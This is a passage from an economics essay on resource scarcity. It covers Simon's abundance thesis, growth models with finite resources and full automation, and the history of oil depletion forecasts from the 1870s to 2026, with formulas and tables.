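Tupy and Pooley think ordinary prices understate how abundant resources have become. They divide a good's price by hourly income to find how long someone must work to buy it. If a good costs $1 and a worker earns $10 an hour, buying it takes six minutes of work. If the price rises to $1.10 and pay rises to $12, it takes five and a half minutes. For American blue-collar workers, the working time needed to buy the five metals fell by about 89% between 1900 and 2018.

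Most of that fall reflects higher pay, since the metals' inflation-adjusted prices changed much less. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how hard a resource is to find, but it helps show whether people can afford it, which matters more for whether everyone can have enough. Pooley points out that the work needed to buy rice has fallen by 87% since 1960, and that poor families gain most because they spend so much of their income on food. An average can still hide people whose pay has hardly risen. The measure would also mean little in an economy where machines did nearly all the work, because few people would live on hourly pay.

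Tupy and Pooley also multiply each person's abundance by the population. They find that total abundance has grown faster than the number of people, and take this as support for Simon's claim that extra people make resources more plentiful. But this total rises automatically with population. Scientific progress could have raised both pay and population, so the calculation can't show that one caused the other.

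### Living on a dwindling resource

The price record comes from a period when extraction rose almost every year. In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal published papers on the harder case, in which use of a finite resource must eventually shrink towards zero. They asked whether an economy could keep consumption up by accumulating machines, buildings and other capital.

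Solow assumed a constant population and no new technology. In a simple version of his model, output Y depends on capital K and resource use R:

Y = K^α × R^β

The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and β is the same for resource use. In this formula, the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource is 1. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.05, doubling the capital reduces the resource needed for the same output by a factor of 2^(0.3/0.05), or 64.

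Suppose people keep output constant and add the same amount of capital every year. Resource use then falls as capital accumulates. If α is larger than β, it falls fast enough for total future use to be finite, so a large enough stock lasts forever. Otherwise, any stock eventually runs out. Capital's share of income is usually around 30%, while Schwerhoff and Stuermer put the share of non-renewable resources at roughly 3% in the early twentieth century, with large spikes since. On those figures, Solow's condition holds easily. However, Solow assumed that capital never wears out. If a fixed percentage wears out each year, output can't stay constant without new technology.

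Stiglitz added new technology and population growth. With an elasticity of 1, consumption per person can be sustained if technology raises output each year by more than β times the rate of population growth. If β is 0.05 and population grows by 1% a year, technology that raises output by just over 0.05% a year is enough.

Dasgupta and Heal examined other values of the elasticity. They also showed that a society that gives less weight to the welfare of later generations may use the resource early and let consumption decline, even if it could have kept consumption constant.

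| Elasticity of substitution | Output from one unit of the resource | Can a finite stock sustain output without new technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Unlimited, and output is possible with none at all | Yes |
| Exactly 1 | Unlimited, but some is always needed | Yes, if α is larger than β and capital does not wear out |
| Below 1 | Has a fixed maximum | No |

A formula with an elasticity of 0.5 shows why there is a maximum:

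Y = 1 / (a/K + b/R)

Even with infinite capital, output can't exceed R/b. If b is 0.1, a stock of 1,000 units of the resource can yield at most 10,000 units of output in total.

New technology can raise that maximum. A stock that would last 50 years at the current rate of use would never run out if people cut their use by 2% each year. Output could still stay constant if inventors got about 2% more out of each unit every year. When the elasticity is below 1, sustaining output depends on whether such improvements can continue. The same elasticity is central to models of full automation.

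Georgescu-Roegen and Daly thought these models ignored physics. Daly compared Solow's economy to baking ever larger cakes with the same few ingredients by adding cooks and ovens. Better ovens can reduce waste, but a cake can't weigh more than its ingredients. Stiglitz replied in 1997 that economists write such models as if they ran forever, but use them to think about the next 50 or 60 years. This is a good defence of the models as a guide to the coming decades, but it implies that they can't show that physical output can grow indefinitely.

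### How easily people can replace energy

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, estimated that the elasticity of substitution between energy and a combination of labour and capital in the United States was very low in the short run. A lorry needs about the same amount of diesel per kilometre whatever diesel costs, so when energy becomes scarce, owners can do little except run their machines less.

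Over decades, however, people design machines that need less energy. Hassler and colleagues estimated how much useful work the economy got from each unit of energy, and found that this amount began rising quickly when the oil shocks hit in the 1970s. In their model, this response lets consumption keep growing even if energy prices rise forever.

An earlier paper, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), found that when energy-saving progress sped up, progress in saving labour and capital tended to slow down. One explanation is that engineers working on fuel economy are unavailable for other work.

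*Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) models a world economy in which substitution is low in the short run but much higher in the long run, and resources take a fairly stable share of total costs. An elasticity of substitution close to 1 would produce the same stability, so over several decades the economy may behave roughly as Solow assumed.

There are two reasons for caution. National data can't easily separate the effect of better machines from that of a shift towards services or imported steel, which also reduces energy use per dollar of output. And the world's energy supply kept growing throughout the period, so the data show how people respond to expensive energy but not how they would manage with a supply that shrank year after year.

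### Losses that prices miss

The best objection to Simon's argument is that a price reflects only what buyers and sellers know and what owners have the right to charge for. Kallis, citing the economist Richard Norgaard, says prices reveal more about investors' beliefs than about physical scarcity. If investors wrongly believe that a mineral is plentiful, it will be cheap.

Livernois demonstrated the problem with a simulation based on Hotelling's rule. He let technology reduce extraction costs, though by less and less over time, and added four unexpected discoveries and random noise. The price eventually began to rise as the resource became scarcer, but an economist who saw only the first 50 or 60 of the 100 periods would have found almost no sign of it.

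Simon's defenders can reply that anyone who foresees a shortage can profit by buying early, which raises the price and gives everyone else a warning. The reply works for metals and oil, which people can store or leave in the ground. But if replacing a resource takes decades, as it seems to with energy, people may still face years of high prices even after a fairly early warning.

Soil is a harder case. A farmer can lose a thin layer of topsoil every year and hide the effect on harvests with extra fertiliser. The price of grain depends on harvests around the world, so it barely changes when one district loses topsoil. Silt from the fields may also fill a reservoir downstream, at no cost to the farmer.

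In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet, about losses of this kind. They offered Simon 15 measures, including temperature, carbon dioxide, tropical forest and the amount of farm soil per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare, and he compared their offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' times. Kirchner reports that a later evaluation found mixed results on the 15 measures and clear gains on Simon's. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, according to *Truth Serum*. People can evidently live longer while some natural systems deteriorate, but a few decades of data can't show how long both trends can continue.

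Economists' usual answer is to supply the missing price. A government can tax pollution, limit the catch in a fishery and let boats trade their shares, or give farmers secure rights to their land. The forest auctions suggest that prices reflect scarcity better when companies must pay for a resource they can see and measure. But markets don't create these rules by themselves. A farmer who owns a field loses money when topsoil washes away, if buyers of the land will test the soil before they make an offer. A tenant on a one-year lease loses very little, and a higher price for grain gives that tenant no reason to build terraces for whoever farms the land next.

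## The view that automation leaves energy, land and minerals as the scarce inputs

Simon called human ingenuity the ultimate resource. If machines could supply both ingenuity and physical work, the remaining scarce inputs would be energy, land and minerals. People who write about full automation disagree about how much this scarcity would matter.

### The promise of abundance

In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the left-wing British writer Aaron Bastani expects an "extreme supply" of energy and raw materials as well as labour. Solar panels would provide the energy, and companies would mine asteroids for metals that run short on Earth. He thinks people could live like today's billionaires if society shared the gains.

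Frase is less sure that resources will be plentiful. Two of his four possible futures combine full automation with scarcity. In the equal one, machines do the work but people still have to ration what they consume. In the unequal one, the rich no longer need workers and come to see the poor as rivals for land and energy.

Leaders of technology companies make predictions closer to Bastani's, though they don't advocate communism. Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". In October 2026 he described self-replicating data centres as "within grasp", as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI plans to direct its robotics programme at building them.

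Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing humanoid robots, told Chinese state media in September 2026 that money might stop mattering. "If you want a castle, robots will build you a castle," he said. Fore (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* that Musk has made similar predictions for years and kept pushing back the date.

Musk has also described a physical bottleneck. In an August post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) reproduces, he estimated that about 15 gigawatts of the AI computing equipment made in 2027 will sit idle that year. Power is hard to find, and data centres also need transformers, wiring and chillers. Self-replicating machines are supposed to shorten such delays.

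### Why machines that build machines end the shortage of labour

In today's economy, labour acts much like a fixed factor, because investment can produce more sewing machines but not more people to run them.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, show what changes if machines can replace workers completely. In the simplest case, output is

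Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. If output is measured in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.5, owners reinvest 40% of output and 10% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10% a year, and nothing in the formula slows it down. If engineers double A, growth rises to 30%.

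Each worker still produces B, so wages need not fall in this simple case, but workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero because the machines' output keeps growing.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap machines would have to be for explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual pace. Using an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they calculated that the computing needed to match one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output could reach 30% growth without any new technology. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is within the range of estimates, growth that fast looks unlikely at the same hardware prices. The calculation also omits land, minerals and the cost of robot bodies.

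### Forethought's industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought, is about robot bodies and how fast physical production could grow once AI can do human work. It divides this growth into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and receive advice as they go. Forethought guesses that this would double the productivity of the average worker and triple that of the average firm, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold.

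In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots. A network of factories can do this if together they can make every part of every machine in the network, so no single robot needs to copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of atoms. Forethought expects small machines to reproduce faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals.

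The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates in two ways that the first doubling under full automation would take about a year:

- American factories produce goods in a year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, after subtracting the cost of materials. At that rate they could replace themselves in about two years, and better management by AI might halve the time or more.
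- A humanoid robot costs perhaps $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace, it would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would add to the cost and stretch this to a year or so.

Both estimates use today's prices for steel, copper and electricity, so they assume that mines and power stations expand as fast as the factories. Forethought's wording varies from "about one year" to "a few years".

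Doublings should then speed up, because manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it. In other industries, costs have typically halved after one to five doublings of production. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the next doubling takes half as long.

Suppose the time it takes the number of robots to double halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. The total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... years, which never exceeds six, so the number of robots would become infinite within six years. Some physical limit must stop the process before then.

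Forethought expects that limit to be energy rather than raw materials. It calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots if each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That would be 10,000 robots per person at the projected population peak, and they would use about 500 times the world's present energy supply. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the robots and run their factories, so the actual number would be lower, but even a hundredth as many would be 100 robots per person.

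The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of the maximum growth rate. Forethought suggests that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But rats eat food that plants have already made from air, water and sunlight, while robots need refined metals and purified silicon, which have to be made from mined ore.

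### What happens when one input cannot grow

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, added the missing input to a model of automation. They call it M, for minerals or matter, and use it to stand for anything in fixed supply, including land and sunlight. Robots, power plants and chip factories count as capital because people or machines can build more of them. Under full automation, output is

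Y = A × (K + L)^a × M^(1−a)

Here A is the general level of technology. Capital K and labour L are added together because machines can do anything workers can. The elasticity of substitution between M and this sum is 1, as in the growth models of the 1974 papers, and M's share of income is constant at 1 − a.

If a = 0.9, M receives 10% of output. If K + L grows tenfold while M stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 10^0.9, or about eight. Each machine then earns 21% less than before, and each hectare of land or ton of ore earns about eight times as much. The owners of M still receive a tenth of the larger total, but workers' share falls because robots receive a growing part of the other nine-tenths.

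Investors stop adding machines when the return is too low to cover wear and compensate them for waiting for their money. Without new technology, growth then ends. How much output grows before that depends on the initial return on machines. If machines return 12% a year at first and investors stop at 10%, output rises only about fivefold. If they return 20% at first, K + L can grow by a factor of 1,024 and output by a factor of 512 before the return falls to 10%. A 512-fold increase would be ample for everyone if people shared it.

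Once machines can replace workers in the model, workers earn no more than a machine that does the same work, and that return falls as machines multiply. In one simulation, Korinek and Suh let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so that some work is always left for people. Without the fixed input M, wages rose forever. With M receiving 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years and had fallen to the return on capital after about 25 years, because M slows investment and automation outpaces it.

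An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, as it does for an economy living on a dwindling resource. With an elasticity of 0.5, a comparable formula is

Y = 1 / (0.9/K + 0.1/M)

where K now includes any remaining workers. Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1, and it can never exceed 1/0.1, or ten.

| Capital | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | M's share of income, elasticity 0.5 |
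|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 63 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 501 | 9.9 | 99% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

The two economies look similar at first but differ greatly later. With an elasticity of 0.5, landowners and mine owners end up with nearly all income. The ceiling on output also depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.8 it would be 10,000 times the starting output instead of ten times, so knowing only that the elasticity is below 1 is little help in predicting when growth would stop. Hassler and colleagues found that energy is hard to replace within a few years but much easier to replace over decades, which suggests that a sudden expansion of robots would meet tighter limits than a gradual one.

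### Getting more from each unit

Inventions that save M change both results. With an elasticity of 0.5, an invention that lets each hectare or ton do the work of two raises the ceiling from 10 to 20. With an elasticity of 1, the same invention raises output by only 7% at first, but it also makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them and output eventually doubles. If inventors get 2% more out of M every year, long-run growth is 2% a year at either elasticity.

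General progress raises the output of all inputs together. If it increases A by 1% a year, growth settles near 1% when the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is 1 and M receives 10% of income, growth settles at 10%, because each improvement allows more machines to be built and the machines substitute for M.

Trammell and Korinek use the optimistic version of this view. They note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today and that this share is not rising appreciably. If resources receive 5% of income, technical progress of 1% a year leads to growth of 20% a year under full automation, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary economy, where only about a third of income goes to capital.

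They think a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals, which electronics manufacturers need, are spread thinly throughout the crust, so companies with enough energy can extract them.

Resources' small share of income today is weaker evidence against this view than it looks. M also starts with a small share in the table, but takes more than half of all income once capital has grown tenfold. Resources may be cheap now because scarce labour holds down demand for them. Growth of 20% a year on a fixed supply of land and minerals would require people to get 20% more out of them every year. The value of farm output per hectare has risen by a little over 2% a year since 2001. Cheap robots might speed that up, but the formula only assumes that they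 would.

Korinek and Suh also consider machines that do research. In their model, automated research can make growth accelerate without limit if no input is fixed. They expect fixed inputs to eventually hold back both production and research, but they did not build a model that combines automated research with fixed inputs.

### How soon the limits would matter

Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish ultimate physical limits, such as the speed of light, from the practical difficulty of acquiring more land, energy and capital. They judge it "very unlikely" that the ultimate limits would block explosive growth this century, because people are so far from reaching them, and only "unlikely" that a practical shortage would.

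They estimated the chance of such a shortage from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since people took up farming, and one major new obstacle appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. From that single case, they put the chance of another obstacle within the next tenfold acceleration at 40%. They then lowered the figure, without giving a new one, because they estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. At 30% a year, output would take about 17 years to grow a hundredfold, so even strict limits of this kind would allow a burst of explosive growth.

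The estimate for land is generous because it compares the 1.5 million square kilometres that people have built on with all 100 million that are habitable. Nearly half of the habitable land is cropland or pasture, and much of the rest is forest. Building on all of it would eliminate that farmland, so food would have to come from somewhere else.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do nearly all work. They advise against high confidence, partly because land, energy and capital might be hard to accumulate quickly. They also worry that their models describe an economy unlike any that economists have observed.

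### The case against explosive growth

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, mainly criticizes that reliance on untested models. It predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but not to 30% a year for long.

A central objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that they depend on a precise condition. If doubling the machines doubles output, growth can continue forever, but if it raises output by even slightly less, returns diminish and growth fades. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that new ideas make up the difference. They calculate that output could still accelerate even if a 1% increase in capital raised output by only 0.68%, provided research stays as productive as economists have estimated. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that research would stay that productive, because new ideas are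 already getting harder to find. It compares extra AI workers to migrant labourers in Qatar, who are so numerous that employers gain little from one more.

The objection holds against endless growth but is much weaker against a large, temporary boom. In the example above, a 512-fold increase was still possible despite diminishing returns when machines were profitable enough.

Another objection is that people can consume only so much. They have 24 hours in a day, and a collector with hundreds of cars can drive only one at a time. If owners of robots used all their income to build more robots, they would soon produce far more than anyone wanted. But billions of people are far from having all they want. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that giving everyone in a typical country the living standard of its richest residents would raise output many times over. If people did run out of things to want,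 growth would end for that reason and not because a resource ran short.

People may also go on paying for human work. Cafés could fully automate coffee, but customers in rich cities pay baristas well. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if people insisted on humans for 10% of tasks, output could rise about 3,000-fold at a moderate elasticity, or 32-fold at a low one. The calculation assumes that machines supply everything else without limit, so it answers the objection about human work but not the one about resources.

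The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says that an economy 30 times the size of today's would need more resources "of the kind that we are currently using" than the world has. Ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would produce an economy that size within a century. Morris concludes that production would have to change profoundly, a conclusion that defenders of Simon would gladly accept. The Foundation for American Innovation expects living standards to level off, but at an "absurdly high" level, with far more than enough for everyone.

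### What machines cannot multiply

Robots could build Musk's castles, but they couldn't create the land for them. Giving each of 10.3 billion people a castle with one hectare of grounds would take up all the habitable land on Earth. Flats in tall towers would need very little land, so robots could house everyone comfortably that way.

Some places would still be scarce. Only a few homes can sit along a particular beach, and building a taller tower behind them doesn't add any beachfront homes. Faster trains can let more people reach a popular city, but its central square stays the same size.

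In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, meaning that their value depends on how one person's share compares with everyone else's. A degree from a leading university helps a graduate stand out because most applicants don't have one. If every university awarded the same degree, employers would rank applicants some other way. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

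As ordinary goods become cheap, people can spend more of their income competing for positional goods. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that this competition could keep measured output rising while adding little to anyone's wellbeing.

A lack of pure status isn't a material shortage, because no amount of energy or copper could put everyone in the top tenth. A person in the bottom tenth may still be warm, healthy and well fed. A sea view is closer to a material good, because the coast is finite, but people can live well without one.

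Land for ordinary housing is different, because everyone needs to live somewhere. Suppose a flat costs $300,000, half for the building and half for the land. If robots cut the cost of building by 90% and the price of land stays the same, the flat's price falls to $165,000. If buyers use their savings to outbid each other for the site, much of the gain goes to the landowner. Full automation would ease competition for sites because people would no longer need to live near their work. It would also leave people who owned neither robots nor land with little money to bid for a site.

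## Oil forecasts from the 1870s to 2026 and how they turned out

Oil is a good test of the three views because people have been predicting its end for about 150 years. Nearly every date they named has passed, but the forecasts failed for different reasons, and a few were more accurate than their reputation suggests. Writers on Simon's side still often treat the missed dates as proof that depletion is no threat.

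### Warnings from Pennsylvania and Washington

The American oil industry began in Pennsylvania in 1859. The most famous early warning dates from 1874, when Pennsylvania's state geologist supposedly said the country had only enough oil to keep its kerosene lamps burning for four years. Popular accounts tend to repeat this claim without naming a report, so it is poor evidence of what geologists believed.

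In the mid-1880s, J. Peter Lesley, then Pennsylvania's state geologist, called the oil boom "a temporary and vanishing phenomenon" and expected it to last another ten or twenty years. Lists of failed forecasts often include this remark, but nearly all American oil then came from Pennsylvania and neighbouring New York, and Pennsylvania's output peaked in 1891 at about 31 million barrels a year. Lesley was roughly right about the fields he knew, but they gave him very little basis for predicting how much oil would be found in Texas.

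In 1909 David Day of the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated that the United States would yield between 10 and 24.5 billion barrels of oil in all. He warned that the supply could run out around 1935 if output kept growing as fast as it had. In 1935 American companies produced about a billion barrels, more than five times as much as in 1909.

Ten years after Day's forecast, the survey's chief geologist, David White, thought about 7 billion barrels remained and that output might peak within three years. Output more than doubled over the next decade. By 1931 the new East Texas field was producing so much that its crude sold for about ten cents a barrel, and the governor sent in troops to shut the wells.

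### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, made the most influential forecast in 1956. He reasoned that a country's oil output must start at zero and end at zero, and that the area under the curve must equal all the oil the country will ever produce. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, points out that Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand. He later used a formula, the logistic curve, for cumulative output:

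Q = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

Here Q is all the oil produced up to year t, U is the total the country will ever recover, k is the growth rate of output in the early years and T is the year of the peak. Output in any one year is then

P = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows at about the rate k. As Q approaches U, the bracket and output both shrink towards zero. Output is highest when half the oil is gone (Q = U/2), so the peak is k × U/2 × 1/2, or kU/4.

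If a country has already produced Q₀ barrels, the number of years until the peak is

ln((U − Q₀)/Q₀) / k

The United States had produced about 52 billion barrels by the end of 1955. With k at 7%, the formula comes close to the dates that Hubbert drew by hand:

| Total ever recovered | Years until peak | Peak year | Peak output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion barrels | 9 | 1965 | 2.6 billion barrels |
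| 200 billion barrels | 15 | 1970 | 3.5 billion barrels |
| 300 billion barrels | 22 | 1978 | 5.3 billion barrels |

Raising the estimate from 150 to 200 billion barrels moves the halfway point by 25 billion barrels. The country would by then be pumping more than 3 billion barrels a year on the higher curve, so a third more oil delays the peak by only about six years, compared with five on Hubbert's own curves.

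Hubbert thought 150 billion barrels was the more likely total. He included the higher figure as a generous allowance and noted that the extra oil was equal to eight East Texas fields. American output peaked in 1970, so his celebrated forecast was the one based on the figure he considered too high. That forecast held up well for the next 38 years, as output fell from 3.5 billion barrels a year to 1.8 billion in 2008.

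Shale then ended the decline. American output passed its 1970 level in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019, more than six times the figure on Hubbert's higher curve for that year. By the end of 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels in all.

Hubbert's forecast for the world failed much sooner. He estimated that the world would recover 1,250 billion barrels in total, and he expected output to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Actual output in 2000 was about twice that, and the world has now used more oil than he thought it would ever recover.

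Deming argues that the method was unsound from the start, because Hubbert had written in 1949 that output could pass through "one or several maxima". In one of Hubbert's own examples, Ohio, output rose to a peak around 1896 and then slowly declined. In another, Illinois, it peaked twice, the second time about four times as high, because prospectors returned in 1937 with seismographs, which use echoes from small explosions to map buried rock. Hubbert forecast the nation's output as if it would follow Ohio's pattern. Ohio itself later departed from that pattern, producing more oil in 2019 than it had in the 1890s.

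That criticism is hard to answer. Deming is less convincing when he traces the error to Hubbert's politics. In the 1930s Hubbert helped found the Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the economy, but his motives don't affect whether a curve fits the data.

### From the 1970s alarms to the Hirsch report

The American peak came three years before the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and many people thought the queues at petrol stations confirmed Hubbert's theory. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world oil output could probably rise for only another six or eight years. His administration soon forced out the USGS director, Vincent McKelvey, who had long argued that ingenuity could enlarge the supply of resources.

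World oil output did stop growing, even sooner than Carter expected, but it stopped because high prices had reduced demand. Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 mb/d in 1980 to less than 4 mb/d in 1985 to support the price, though its oilfields could have produced far more.

Interest in depletion revived in 1998, when the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère published *The End of Cheap Oil* in Scientific American. They used an industry database to credit each field's oil to the year the field was discovered, and found that discoveries had peaked in the 1960s. They also suspected that members of the exporters' cartel OPEC had exaggerated their reserves in the 1980s to win larger production quotas. They expected output of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, to start falling before 2010.

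Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had once worked with Hubbert, rearranged the logistic formula to estimate U from production data alone:

P/Q = k × (1 − Q/U)

If output follows Hubbert's curve, a graph of P/Q against Q, where P is annual production and Q is cumulative production, is a straight line that reaches zero when Q equals the total that will ever be produced. Deffeyes extended the line for the world and estimated a total of about 2 trillion barrels. In *Beyond Oil* (2005) he put the halfway point on Thanksgiving Day of that year, partly as a joke, and later moved it to 16 December. The method works only if the line stays straight. A new source of oil bends it upward, and the earlier data can't be used to predict this.

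In a 2005 report for the US Department of Energy, Robert Hirsch and two colleagues listed other people's forecasts of when oil output would peak, which ranged from 2006 to 2025 or later, and asked how long it would take to prepare. They calculated that if governments waited until the peak to start a crash programme of substitutes and efficient vehicles, the world would be short of liquid fuel for more than twenty years. Starting ten years before the peak would still leave a shortage lasting about a decade, and only starting twenty years before it might avoid one.

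In the same year, the energy banker Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. Julian Simon's widow, Rita, joined Tierney's side. The average was about $71.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's state geologist, 1874 | Unclear, quoted second-hand | Four years of oil left | American output kept rising |
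| Lesley, mid-1880s | Judgment of known fields | Boom over in 10 to 20 years | Pennsylvania peaked in 1891, but the country did not |
| Day, 1909 | Estimated total and growing use | American oil gone by about 1935 | About a billion barrels produced in 1935 |
| White, 1919 | Estimate of remaining oil | American peak within about three years | Output more than doubled in ten years |
| Hubbert, 1956, United States | Hand-drawn bell curve | Peak in 1965, or 1970 with more oil | Peak in 1970, surpassed in 2018 |
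| Hubbert, 1956, world | Hand-drawn bell curve | Peak around 2000 | Output in 2000 was twice his figure and still rising |
| Carter, 1977 | Government assessments | World output could rise until 1983–85 | Fell after 1979 as demand fell, then recovered |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Discoveries field by field | Conventional oil declines before 2010 | Conventional crude levelled off, but total output rose |
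| Deffeyes, 2005 | Straight line fitted to output | World peak in late 2005 | Total output kept rising |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 2005 | Survey of forecasts, study of lead times | No date of their own | No shortage caused by depletion by 2026 |

### Testing the method on many regions

One country is too little evidence to judge whether bell curves describe oil production in general. In *Testing Hubbert* (2007), Adam Brandt examined 139 oil-producing regions, ranging from American states to continents. For each region, he compared a bell curve with straight-line and exponential models of output, using symmetrical and lopsided versions. Bell curves fitted some regions well but were not reliably better than the alternatives. Output usually fell more slowly than it had risen, and a slower decline leaves more time to adapt.

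The UK Energy Research Centre's *Global Oil Depletion* (2009) reviewed more than 500 studies. It found that fitting curves to past data tends to underestimate how much oil people will eventually recover, and that different curves can fit the same data about equally well but give very different totals. It still concluded that conventional oil output would probably peak before 2030, with a significant risk of a peak before 2020.

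Part of its reasoning was that extra oil would delay the peak only briefly. Suppose the world has used 1 trillion barrels out of 2 trillion and k is 5%. Another 200 billion barrels would delay the peak by less than four years, or about a week for each billion. This follows from the formula, but it assumes people would use the extra oil to keep output growing quickly. World oil use has grown much more slowly since the 1970s than before, and slower growth makes extra oil last longer.

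### What the forecasts left out

Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared oil reserves to the stock on a shop's shelves, which the owner keeps replenishing. His favourite example was the Kern River field in California. In 1942, after more than forty years of production, its remaining reserves were 54 million barrels. Over the next 44 years the field produced 736 million barrels and still had about 970 million left, largely because companies had learned to inject steam to thin its heavy oil.

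Geologists call such increases reserve growth. Hubbert knew that old estimates had usually been too low, but he thought better extraction would only slow the decline after the peak. In 1949 he argued about this with another geologist, A. I. Levorsen, who said that an undiscovered oil pool exists only as an idea in a geologist's mind. Hubbert called this metaphysical and replied that opinions don't change the amount of oil in the ground. Both had a point, since the amount of oil is a physical fact, but forecasters can only estimate it, and their estimates change with technology.

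Like the World3 model, the curves also leave out prices, so they don't account for how drillers and motorists respond when oil becomes expensive. Output can also follow a bell curve when the resource hasn't run out. Deming notes that Pennsylvania's hard coal output followed one closely because customers switched to other fuels, although plenty of coal remains.

Hydraulic fracturing was the largest omission, although Hubbert was unusually well placed to foresee its importance. He co-wrote a classic paper on its mechanics in 1957. Companies then used fracturing to improve ordinary wells. Geologists knew that shale contained oil, but the rock's pores are so small and poorly connected that the oil hardly flows. Horizontal drilling eventually let companies crack a thin layer of shale along a mile or more of its length. Years of oil at $100 a barrel helped them pay to perfect the method.

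Adelman and his colleague Michael Lynch warned in 1997 that forecasts based on a fixed total of oil would be too pessimistic. Lynch kept up the criticism for years, and events have supported him on the amount of oil.

### Where the peak oil side was right

Supporters of peak oil theory reply that Campbell and Laherrère were writing about conventional oil, and that its output did level off. The IEA's 2018 *World Energy Outlook* dated the peak of conventional crude to 2008, at 69.5 million barrels a day. Most of the growth in oil supply since then has come from American shale, Canadian oil sands and liquids separated from natural gas.

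Oil also stopped being cheap. The international benchmark, Brent crude, averaged about $13 a barrel in 1998 and $97 in 2008. Between 2000 and 2013, companies roughly tripled their annual spending on oil and gas production for a fairly small increase in oil output. Optimistic forecasts were badly wrong. In 2005 the consultancy CERA expected the world's production capacity to grow by as much as 16 mb/d by 2010, but output rose by only a few mb/d. Lynch wrote in 2009 that the price would probably fall back towards $30, but it averaged more than $100 from 2011 to 2013. It fell to $30 in 2016 but soon recovered.

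The replacement oil also takes more energy to produce. Nathan Gagnon, Charles Hall and Lysle Brinker estimated in 2009 that oil and gas companies obtained about 35 units of energy for each unit they spent in 1999, but only 18 in 2006. Although the ratio nearly halved, the share of energy left over for customers fell only from 97% to 94%. The loss becomes serious at much lower ratios, such as 5 to 1, where a fifth of the energy goes back into production.

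The best argument on this side is how fast existing wells decline. A shale well often loses more than half its output in its first year, so drillers have to keep adding new wells to maintain output. The IEA estimated in 2025 that world oil output would fall by about 5.5 million barrels a day (mb/d) each year if companies stopped investing, compared with just under 4 mb/d in 2010. Faster decline makes supply depend more on continued drilling, but it doesn't mean that a peak is near.

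### Forecasts of peak demand

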